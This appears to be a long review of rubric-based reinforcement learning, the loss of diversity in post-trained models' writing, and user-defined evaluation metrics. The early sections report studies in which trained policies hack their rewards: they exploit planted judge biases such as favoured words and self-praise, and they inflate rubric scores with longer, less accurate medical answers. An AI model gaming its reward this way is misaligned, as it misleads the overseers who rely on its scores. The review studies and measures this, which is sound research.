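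A stronger judge helped a lot. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly gave credit about one-seventh as many times as GPT-4o-mini, though it made much the same kinds of mistakes. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 out of 1 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the stronger judge finished at 0.316.

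Stopping the weaker run at its peak would have saved most of the gain, but the training judge's score kept rising, so it couldn't show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They had the policy write an answer after seeing the rubric, then compared how probable the policy found that answer with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In every run, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest scores. A developer can compute it without paying for a panel of frontier models.

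In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted weaknesses in a judge to study how a policy finds them. They added half a point to the rubric score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, a particular format or praise for itself. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, which used instruction-following and health prompts.

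In the instruction-following runs, the model began to exploit favoured words around step 116, format around step 301 and self-praise around step 478. From the start, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, so ordinary training was already encouraging them, whereas self-praise was more common in bad answers. By that logic, the most dangerous biases are towards features that often accompany quality, as length does in summaries.

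The policies with a planted bias also did worse at writing. They scored between 3.3 and 4.0 on WritingBench, while policies trained without one scored 4.1 and 4.4. The original model scored 4.5, so rubric training on these tasks had not improved its writing even without a planted bias.

### Rubrics that leave out what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether a good judge is enough. They had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those of the untrained model. Panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared the answers as a whole, without the rubric.

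In their ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The overall rating fell by 1.02. Answers had become nearly three times as long and contained more false claims.

The likely cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. The share of criteria the policy met rose from 28% to 43% for the first kind and fell from 52% to 50% for the second. Listing what a good answer should mention is far easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. The HealthBench rubrics, which physicians wrote, were more balanced, but 76% of the weight still went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something.

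The size of the reversal depends partly on how the researchers set up the overall comparison. They told the panel to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long answer with several mistakes below a short, accurate one. Those instructions are reasonable for medicine, but they emphasize the qualities that the rubric neglected. Also, people did not make these comparisons. In a separate check, the panel members agreed with medical and scientific experts on individual criteria about as consistently as the experts agreed with each other, but the check did not cover overall preferences.

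None of these policies wrote fiction, so the percentages don't apply to stories. The omission problem probably does apply, and may be worse. A doctor can list most of what a safe answer about chest pain should contain, but much of what makes a story good is in its execution, which a criterion like "builds to a surprise" doesn't capture. False credit would also be harder to measure, because frontier models do only modestly better than chance at judging many pairs of AI-written stories, so a panel of them would be a poor reference for fiction.

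Fixed rubrics can fail for stories too. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used a fixed rubric to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short fiction. The reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its original version did not consistently improve after the first few hundred steps. This could happen if the rubric scoring gave credit the stories hadn't earned or if the rubric omitted qualities that matter, and the experiment does not separate the two.

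### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of the rubric at every training step. All drafts for a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score at only some steps, while an answer that is better in many ways scores higher at nearly every step.

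They tested this on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger judge that measured the results. The table shows Claude's scores, in per cent, for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
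| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised scores late in training by up to two points on medicine and seven on science, and by up to three on medicine with a 4-billion-parameter model. It hardly changed the peak scores, so its main effect was to slow the decline. On science, the run without dropout scored ten points higher at its peak than the dropout run did late in training. A developer who can tell when to stop training therefore gains more from stopping then than from dropout, but dropout requires nothing extra and can be combined with early stopping.

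Repeated criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward tidy headings and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together in only one step out of eight. Yang and colleagues therefore group criteria with similar wording and drop each group as a whole, which removes the reward for headings in half of the steps. This improved Claude's scores further in both fields and at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the drafts lowered them. In medicine, the late score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for the unmodified rubric.

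Dropout would not make Story A, the better ghost story, win. Story B meets all five criteria, so it scores 1.0 whichever ones remain. Story A meets only two, and Yang and colleagues always keep at least three, so it scores lower than B at every step. Hiding criteria makes narrow tricks less reliable, but it can't reward a quality missing from the rubric.

### Comparing stories one criterion at a time

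Motwani and colleagues changed two things about rubric training for fiction. First, the judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compares drafts instead of marking them. For each criterion, it compares every draft with the seven others for the same prompt, and a draft's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. In the lighthouse example, Story A would beat B on description and surprise, which carry weights of 2 and 3, and lose on the other three criteria. Each story would get half of the total weight, so B would no longer have an advantage.

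The second change is a curriculum. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion carries half the weight, and the older ones share the other half, so three criteria have weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The researchers chose the interval after training models on a single criterion each, such as plot coherence. Each model kept improving on its criterion for 200 steps, but its stories as a whole were best after about 100 and then got worse.

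The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred each trained model's stories to the original model's on two creative writing benchmarks, in per cent.

| Training | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, drafts marked separately | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| The same with random criteria dropped | 65.7 | 55.4 |
| Fixed rubric, drafts compared | 69.6 | 68.2 |
| Curriculum, drafts marked separately | 55.7 | 61.4 |
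| Curriculum, drafts compared | 73.9 | 69.3 |

Comparing drafts accounts for most of the improvement. The curriculum adds about four points on FictionBench and one on the other benchmark, but each FictionBench result comes from only 40 pairs of stories, which GPT-5.2 judged seven times each. The order of the criteria seems to make a bigger difference, since win rates for three random orders ranged from 74% to 81% on FictionBench and from 51% to 72% on the other benchmark. Dropping random criteria helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other, so it is still unclear whether this kind of dropout helps with fiction.

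The pattern reversed on health questions, where the curriculum brought most of the gain even when the judge marked answers separately. That setup improved the HealthBench score by 13.4%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric and 14.6% for the full method. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can mark a criterion like "lists all side effects" fairly well from a single answer, but needs to compare two texts to assess whether a plot is clear.

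A KL penalty, the standard restraint on over-optimisation, nearly eliminated the benefit of training for fiction. The model trained with it beat its original version only 50.5% of the time on FictionBench. The penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, and at the strength the researchers used, the stories changed little as a result.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the model trained with the full method and one from the original model. On average, they preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, close to GPT-5.2's figures. The evidence that the trained model also writes better stories than a model trained on a fixed rubric comes entirely from model judges.

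## Does preference training make writing more alike?

Trained chatbots write more alike than the raw models they start from, but preference training is only partly responsible. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four small current models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini, using prompts such as "Tell me a story". Just over half the stories contained a lighthouse, and about a quarter contained the name Elias.

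Any one of these stories might be good, and a metric that scores one text at a time can't detect the repetition because each story's score does not depend on the others. Suppose one policy writes the same story for every request and the reward model gives it 8, while another writes a new story each time and averages 7.9. The first policy earns more reward, and only the KL penalty counts against it. People who each rate a single story miss the repetition too. *Echoes in AI* (2025) compares this to a teacher marking essays that students wrote with a chatbot, each of which may seem original until the teacher has read several.

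### Measuring variety

Researchers usually measure output diversity by having a model answer the same prompt several times and comparing the answers. The simplest measures count how many different words and short phrases the answers contain. These counts miss repeated plots, since "The keeper lit the lamp" and "An old man kindled his lantern" share no words but describe the same event.

Measures based on embeddings are better at catching this. For *K* texts with embeddings *e<sub>i</sub>*, the usual score is the average distance between pairs:

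$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\bigr)$$

Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones score close to 1. The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate how many really different texts a set contains. If a set has eight copies of one story and eight of an unrelated one, its Vendi score is 2.

Neither score considers quality, so a model that writes gibberish can do very well on both. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore measure "effective semantic diversity", which gives credit for variety only among acceptable outputs. For stories, they calculate the distance between two texts as

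$$d_{ij} = V_i\,V_j\,(1 - S_{ij})$$

where *V* is a text's quality and *S<sub>ij</sub>* is how similar the two texts are. GPT-4.1 mini estimates both on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What narrows at each stage

Few companies release the intermediate versions of their models. The Allen Institute for AI releases them for its OLMo models, so researchers can compare the base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the version after each later training stage. These later stages are called post-training.

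In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models answer each prompt 16 times, across 15 tasks that included summaries, stories and mathematics. One version reasons before it answers, and another answers directly. The table shows how much of the base model's embedding diversity each post-training stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

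| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Most of the loss of diversity came from supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. The reasoning version had imitated about 2.3 million answers from only two models, while the direct version learned from a wider range of sources. Those two models had already been through post-training, so some of this loss may be an indirect effect of preference training. DPO reduced the reasoning version's diversity only a little, perhaps because little was left. Models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO, kept 93% of its diversity, but their answers were much less reliable.

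On story prompts, the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 for the base model to about 0.20 for both finished versions. The Vendi score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, which means that sixteen stories from a finished version had about as much variety as two or three completely different ones. The word-based measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for the reasoning version, so that measure alone would have suggested that its stories had become more varied. An LLM judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

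Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, studied variation within stories as well as between them. They gave a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model the openings of human stories and compared its continuations with the originals. The table gives their results for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*. "Unevenness" is how much the jumps in subject between consecutive sentences vary in size, relative to the average jump. It is higher for human writers because they stay on a subject for a while and then make a large jump.

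| | Human | Base | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | – | – | 7.5% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | – | – | 13% |
| Emotionally neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | – | – | 45% |

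Here DPO had a clear effect of its own. When the model continued the same opening five times, the variation in style among the continuations fell to 83% of the base model's level after fine-tuning and to roughly 40% after DPO. The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, changed little. These findings are compatible with the results for the smaller OLMo models, which concern variation in meaning rather than style.

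Li and colleagues write that the final model was further than the base model from *The New Yorker*'s human writers on emotion. Their figures show the opposite for conflict and surprise, since the base model overdid both by more than the final model underdid them. The two models were about equally far off on neutral sentences, but the base model wrote too few and the final model too many.

The final model also adapted less to the text it was continuing. In the human originals, the combined share of conflict and surprise differed by 17.8 percentage points between *The New Yorker* and a free self-publishing site. In the model's continuations, the largest gap between any two collections was 3.3 points. No readers took part, so it is unknown whether people would notice or mind the flatter rhythm.

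The step from the base model to fine-tuning is harder to interpret because the prompts changed too. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the later versions received it inside a chat template, the fixed formatting that marks who is speaking. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that such templates alone reduce the variety of a model's output, even when its word choice is set to be more random.

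### Counting only the usable texts

Shypula and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They compared base, fine-tuned and preference-trained models on 100 story prompts and 108 open-ended programming tasks. The preference-trained models were often less diverse by measures that ignore quality, but they were more diverse than the others on both kinds of task by effective semantic diversity, which takes quality into account.

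An example with invented numbers shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model's stories have an average quality of 0.3 and pairs of them differ by 0.7. If every story has the average quality, the effective diversity is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.06. A preference-trained model whose stories have a quality of 0.8 but differ by only 0.3 scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.19. Its effective diversity is three times as high, although its stories differ less than half as much. In the programming tasks, where running a program showed whether it worked, the preference-trained models' working programs differed less from one another, but the models produced many more of them.

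For stories, the result also depends on how GPT-4.1 mini rates quality. If it favours polished AI prose, as other judges have, the formula multiplies that bias by itself, because every comparison uses the quality ratings of both texts.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on tasks with checkable answers by measuring diversity again among only the correct answers. When models had to follow formatting instructions, 83% of the loss in diversity remained, so it was mostly real narrowing. In mathematics, 57% to 64% remained. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% remained, so training had mainly removed wrong answers there. Doing the same calculation for stories would require first deciding which stories count as correct.

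The choice of baseline matters as much as the definition. A base model is an odd standard for variety, since its style in the *New Yorker* test varied six times as much as the human authors' did. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) instead compares models with a target set of texts, and finds that some are too varied and others not varied enough, depending on the model and the data. Someone who asks for ten story ideas and discards the bad ones is probably better off with a preference-trained model. But a magazine that receives submissions from a thousand people using the same chatbot has to compare them with what a thousand writers would have sent, and by that standard the trained models' writing varies too little.

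### A taste for the familiar

The best-developed explanation for the narrowing is typicality bias, the tendency of annotators to prefer familiar-sounding text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, write the reward that a model learns from people's choices as

$$r = q + \alpha \log p + \varepsilon$$

Here *q* is the text's true quality, and *p* is the probability that a base model gives it, used to measure how typical the text is. The number α sets the size of the bonus for typical text, and ε is noise.

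They estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a set of chatbot answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but people tended to rate the more probable one as more helpful, which they should not have done if familiarity did not matter to them. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

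The effect on training follows from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective. Among texts that are equally good, the ideal policy gives each a probability proportional to

$$p^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Without any bias, γ is 1 and the policy keeps the base model's mixture. Suppose that three equally good openings have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is twice β, then γ is 3 and the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%. The bonus works as a tie-breaker, and creative writing has many ties.

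HelpSteer is weak evidence about fiction because it consists of ordinary assistant answers. Holding correctness fixed also doesn't control for other merits, such as clarity. If clear writing tends to be more predictable, some of the measured bias is a sound preference for clarity.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of Tulu 3, another open model, on a poetry task. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. DPO roughly halved the remaining diversity, but supervised fine-tuning removed more in total. Typicality bias in preference labels can't explain that earlier drop, because it happened before the model was trained on those labels.

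### Where Elias came from

Familiarity also doesn't easily explain why words such as "lighthouse" recur in generated stories. Hamilton and Mimno identified 11 words, including "Elias", "keeper" and "lighthouse", and found at least one of them in 88.3% of the generated stories. "Elias" occurs about 2,430 times per million words in those stories, compared with 2.7 times in contemporary novels, and it is also rare on the web. A base model might still give the name a high probability after the words "Write a story", but nobody has shown that it does.

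They looked for the source in the training data of OLMo 3, one of the four models. Of the nearly 79,000 stories in its post-training data, about 3,000 contained at least one of the 11 words. The share rose with each stage, from 3.0% of stories used for supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% for DPO and 10.9% for reinforcement learning.

This suggests that the later stages are involved, but one story in nine is still far below 88%. A model that imitated the data in proportion would not write about lighthouses so often, so something in training must amplify them. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and write harmless stories about keepers and clockmakers instead. They did not test this, and they counted only the preferred text in each preference pair. If the rejected texts mention lighthouses just as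 often, it is not obvious why DPO would favour them, so comparing the preferred and rejected texts would be an easy and useful next step.

### Do the judges become conventional too?

If post-training also made models favor predictable text, using them as judges would make writing even more alike, because each new model would learn from a judge that marked down anything unusual. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with models from every stage of two 7-billion-parameter families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The models wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

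The writing became more predictable after training. Surprisal per token, measured with a base model from the other family, was 7% to 9% lower for the trained OLMo-2 models' stories than for their own base model's stories, and 24% to 25% lower for Zephyr. Nearly all of this change came with supervised fine-tuning.

When the trained judges chose the better of two stories, their preference for the more predictable one hardly changed, and no judge's grew by as much as one percentage point. This estimate is rough because it rests on only ten story prompts, and the data are consistent with growth of up to about five points on the pairs that differed most. The OLMo-2 base model already slightly preferred predictable stories, so a judge may have this preference without having learned it in post-training.

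Training did damage the judges in another way. When asked which story was "more creative", no trained judge reliably preferred a story to a copy with its words in random order. One of the Zephyr judges chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. All of them passed the same check when asked which was "better". A developer who uses a small model to reward creativity should test it on scrambled text first. Larger judges may well pass this check, but Nik Khah and Bahreini did not test any.

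### Getting variety back

One remedy changes the preference training itself. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, multiply the DPO loss for each pair by a weight δ, which measures how unusual the chosen story is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \delta_{\text{chosen}} \times \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$$

δ is a story's average embedding distance from the other stories for the same prompt, rescaled so that the smallest value is 0 and the average is 1. Four stories with distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 would get weights of 0, 1, 1 and 2. The model learns most from stories that were both popular and unusual, and nothing from pairs in which the most typical story won.

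They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way on stories from r/WritingPrompts, using upvotes to determine which story was preferred. The model's stories were about as varied as the human-written stories in the dataset. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which evaluators chose each model's set of four stories. In the remaining comparisons, the evaluators were undecided.

| | Weighted DPO | GPT-4o | Weighted DPO | Ordinary DPO |
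|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the best story | 68 | 24 | 50 | 34 |
| More diverse | 100 | 0 | 62 | 26 |

The difference in quality from ordinary DPO could be due to chance. Five of the researchers did the evaluation, reading summaries instead of full stories and not knowing which model had written what. Much of the lead over GPT-4o in variety probably comes from training on stories by many different people, since the model trained with ordinary DPO was also more varied than GPT-4o.

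Some of the weighted model's variety may come from stories that don't follow the prompt. One prompt was a line of dialogue, "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." Three of GPT-4o's four stories were about a nervous new ruler, and the fourth was about a nervous new manager. The weighted model's four stories included one about a couple sheltering from a storm and one about a child who goes diving, and the published one-sentence summaries of those two don't mention a king.

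The method also needs plenty of stories per prompt. With at most four, the quality score fell because too many pairs had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored the quality but reduced the gain in diversity.

Training for diversity can also favour short texts by accident, because they score higher on common diversity measures. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) applied an earlier method to five-sentence stories and found that the winners it chose were on average 50 words shorter than the losers. They trained only on pairs whose lengths differed by five words or fewer, and 3,000 such pairs were enough to increase diversity. Even methods that pass the usual tests may leave deeper repetition. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, reports that stories still converged on the same emotional arcs and kinds of opening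 after training meant to preserve diversity.

Users can get some variety back without any training. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five answers, each with its probability. Their reasoning is that a request for one story brings out the most typical story, while a request for a spread of stories brings out something closer to the range that the base model learned. By embedding distance, this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one text at a time. People saw smaller gains when they rated the diversity of pairs from 1 to 4:

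| | One at a time | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain in diversity came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise finds that on simple questions with many right answers, asking for probabilities does about as well as just asking for many answers, and sometimes worse. The probabilities seem to matter more for poems and stories. Quality fell somewhat, according to an LLM judge, though it fell less for larger models and rose when they also reasoned first.

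On the Tulu poems, this prompt kept diversity at around 30% after DPO, compared with 10.8% for a direct request. The model could therefore still produce much of the variety that was missing from its direct answers after post-training. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes at the time of use could not solve the problem alone, but the change they tested was switching off the model's reasoning, not asking for several answers.

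A developer with access to a model's weights can also merge the model with its base model. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, take the earlier layers from the aligned model and the later layers from the base model, with no further training. They expected the later layers to matter most for variety of content. Taking more layers from the base model generally moved variety towards the base model's level. In Llama 2, it also generally lowered the quality of translations and summaries. For most settings, merging offered a better trade-off than raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each word more random. Temperatures above the usual 1.0 sharply reduced quality.

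Sumita and colleagues did not measure the quality of stories, so the effect of merging on the quality of fiction is unknown. The aligned version of their second model, Qwen 2.5, did worse than the base model, probably because it lacked a chat template, so its results are weak evidence of how much merging lowers performance. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) mixes the weights differently. It trains the base model on more creative writing, then adds back an adjustable fraction of the changes that turned the original base model into an assistant, and finishes with reinforcement learning.

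### Why summaries need less variety

A reader usually needs only one summary of a text, and the source limits what it can contain. If a tenant asks a chatbot to summarise the same lease twice and only one summary mentions the notice period, the variety is a fault. In the OLMo 3 experiments, summaries became much less diverse, but a model judge's win rates for news summaries rose from 26–48% for the base model to 83–95% for the finished models. Losing diversity for that kind of gain is reasonable in summarisation, but much more doubtful in storytelling.

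Readers don't want summaries of different sources to sound the same. The over-optimised summariser of 2020 described a broken fridge and a rent dispute in nearly the same words. Developers also need some variety among drafts of the same summary during training, because best-of-N selection gains nothing from eight identical drafts and a labeller can't express a preference between two copies of the same text.

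## How do users and developers choose their own metrics of quality?

Published metrics measure qualities that researchers chose, such as coherence or resemblance to upvoted stories. A charity that summarises landlords' letters for tenants has more specific needs, and a novelist may care about something that no benchmark covers. Both can build a user-defined quality metric, a set of checks based on their own criteria. This has become easy, because they can write a criterion in one sentence and have an LLM judge apply it. But people often don't know their criteria until they have read some outputs, and the judge may not apply those criteria as intended.

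### A metric in five steps

Suppose the charity wants to catch bad summaries before tenants see them. It first decides that a summary should be short, give the dates that matter and say nothing that the letter doesn't support. It then turns each criterion into a pass-or-fail check. A program can count words and look for dates, but checking for support takes an LLM judge, whose prompt should explain the criterion in detail. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that more detailed instructions tended to keep a judge's scores steadier when the wording of the prompt changed.

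Next, a caseworker reads 40 summaries and marks 24 as good and 16 as bad, without seeing the results of the checks. The charity then compares the checks with these grades. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks catch, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that they reject. The numbers here are invented:

| Check | Bad summaries caught (of 16) | Good summaries rejected (of 24) |
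|---|---|---|
| At most 80 words (code) | 3 | 5 |
| Includes every date in the letter (code) | 8 | 9 |
| Says only what the letter supports (judge) | 5 | 2 |
| **First version, all checks** | **12 (coverage 0.75)** | **12 (false failure rate 0.50)** |
| At most 120 words (code) | 2 | 1 |
| Gives the date by which the tenant must act (judge) | 7 | 1 |
| Says only what the letter supports (judge) | 5 | 2 |
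| **Revised version, all checks** | **12 (coverage 0.75)** | **4 (false failure rate 0.17)** |

The totals can be lower than the sum of the rows because some summaries fail two checks. The first version of the checks rejects half of the good summaries. The caseworker reads those and finds that the date check fails any summary that omits the date at the top of the letter, and that some letters need summaries of more than 80 words. The last step is to revise the checks, which here removes two-thirds of the false failures without reducing coverage.

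A single check can have low coverage and still be useful, since it looks for only one fault. But a long list of fairly accurate checks can make a poor filter, because their false failures add up. Four checks that each reject 10% of good summaries would together reject 34% of them if their mistakes were independent.

Forty grades is also a small sample. With 16 bad summaries, a measured coverage of 0.75 could mean a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The revised figures are probably too favourable, because the charity changed the checks to fit these same grades.

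### EvalGen

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that guides developers through choosing criteria for evaluating a model's outputs. A developer starts with a prompt and a set of outputs, and can then ask GPT-4 to suggest criteria, write their own, or grade at least five outputs first. Each criterion appears as an editable sentence, with a switch that sets whether code or an LLM checks it.

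GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, and EvalGen runs them on all the outputs. Meanwhile the developer marks outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches these grades. A report card shows the coverage *C* and false failure rate *F*, and combines them into an alignment score:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{2\,C\,(1-F)}{C + (1-F)}$$

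Rejecting everything scores 0, and tossing a coin scores 0.5. The charity's checks go from 0.60 to 0.79 after revision.

The researchers compared EvalGen on two tasks with SPADE, an earlier tool that writes and selects checks without asking the user for criteria. One task was to extract information from 84 conversations between doctors and patients without revealing anyone's identity. The other was to write descriptions of 100 Amazon products from their reviews.

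| | EvalGen, medical | SPADE, medical | EvalGen, products | SPADE, products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| False failure rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Alignment | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

EvalGen did at least as well as SPADE with fewer checks, and it used only 16 grades per task while SPADE used all of them. But neither tool produced a metric a clinic could rely on, since 18 of the 27 bad medical outputs passed. On product descriptions, EvalGen's checks caught about 36 of the 49 bad ones but also rejected about 20 of the 51 good ones. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs themselves, so the comparison mostly shows that it helps to know what you want from the outputs.

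### Criteria drift

Nine practitioners who had built products with language models then tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. They had 100 outputs to work with, from a prompt that asked GPT-3.5 to find up to three well-known people or things in a tweet and describe each in a sentence, without extracting hashtags.

Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by the suggested criteria. They were less convinced by the finished checks. Their ratings of whether the checks matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

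Some of the mismatch came from the code. One participant didn't want Nike listed at all if the tweet mentioned it only as "#Nike", while another wanted Nike listed without the hashtag symbol. Both got a check that only looked for the symbol, which suited the second participant but not the first. More grading would not have helped the first participant, because every candidate check implemented the criterion incorrectly in a similar way.

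The main problem was that participants needed criteria to grade outputs but were still working out those criteria as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Five participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of fault, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

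Because of drift, early and late grades follow different standards, so comparing checks with all the grades gives a muddled result. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades. It is better to regrade the early outputs once the criteria have changed, and several participants did revise their grades.

Grading one criterion at a time may also help, since three participants found it hard to keep all their criteria in mind. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports similar trouble among people grading chatbot answers. They relied on surface cues such as length and number of references, and merged several criteria into a few overall impressions.

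Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never fully settle, because they depend on the outputs people see, so a new model or prompt can change them again. They compare this with teachers who adjust a marking scheme as they read more students' work. There is good evidence that criteria change early on, but their experiment can't establish that they keep changing, because most participants worked on a task that someone else had set, in a single short session. A caseworker who has read landlords' letters for years may have much firmer criteria.

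Reading outputs one by one may also be a poor way to find criteria for a scale with several levels. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) argues that people also need to compare outputs across scores to see what outputs with the same score have in common and how they differ from the rest. The charity could sort its summaries into piles before describing what distinguishes a 3 from a 4.

### Learning, or fitting to the examples?

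People who change their criteria after reading outputs don't necessarily improve them. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. The participants were five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten people who had used such professionals' services and five language models. All of them wrote criteria for chatbot answers after reading only the prompt, then refined or added criteria after reading three answers.

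Before seeing any answers, the experts based their criteria on professional knowledge. One dietitian wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. The lay users cared more about clear layout, plain language and cost, and the language models' criteria mostly restated the prompt. After reading the answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 4.2 criteria about whether an answer was understandable, which none of their first criteria had covered.

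Some of the later criteria corrected mistakes. For instance, one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an answer recommended it. Other criteria described things the answers already did. After one answer began by saying that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should say this right away. The three groups' criteria also became more alike, often around features the answers shared.

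Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether this is real drift or something closer to overfitting. If reading outputs helps people work out what they want, the later criteria deserve more weight. If it mainly draws attention to what the current model does, a metric built on those criteria will score the model's habits highly and miss whatever all three answers left out. The experiment doesn't show which is happening, since nobody applied the criteria to new answers. A direct test would have people judge answers from a different model, then check whether the earlier or the later criteria better predict those judgements.

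Their proposed workflow guards against overfitting by getting criteria from people at different stages. Experts write criteria before seeing any outputs, and review outputs later if the budget allows. Ordinary users contribute during usability tests, when they are reading outputs anyway. Language models draft routine checks from the prompt alone. Nobody has tested the workflow in practice, and it partly conflicts with the experience of EvalGen's users. The two who graded outputs before choosing criteria found doing so very useful, and another regretted not grading first.

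The charity could do both. Before reading any summaries, a housing lawyer could list what a tenant must not miss, and tenants could comment on the wording afterwards. If the charity records when it added each criterion, it can later check whether the additions still make sense for a new model.

### Rubrics for people's own writing

Writers face the same questions when they set criteria for their own work. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a person writes a rubric and GPT-4.1 applies it to a text. GPT-4.1 also grades the rubric itself, using a "rubric of rubrics", on whether its criteria suit the task, its levels are distinct and its descriptions are precise.

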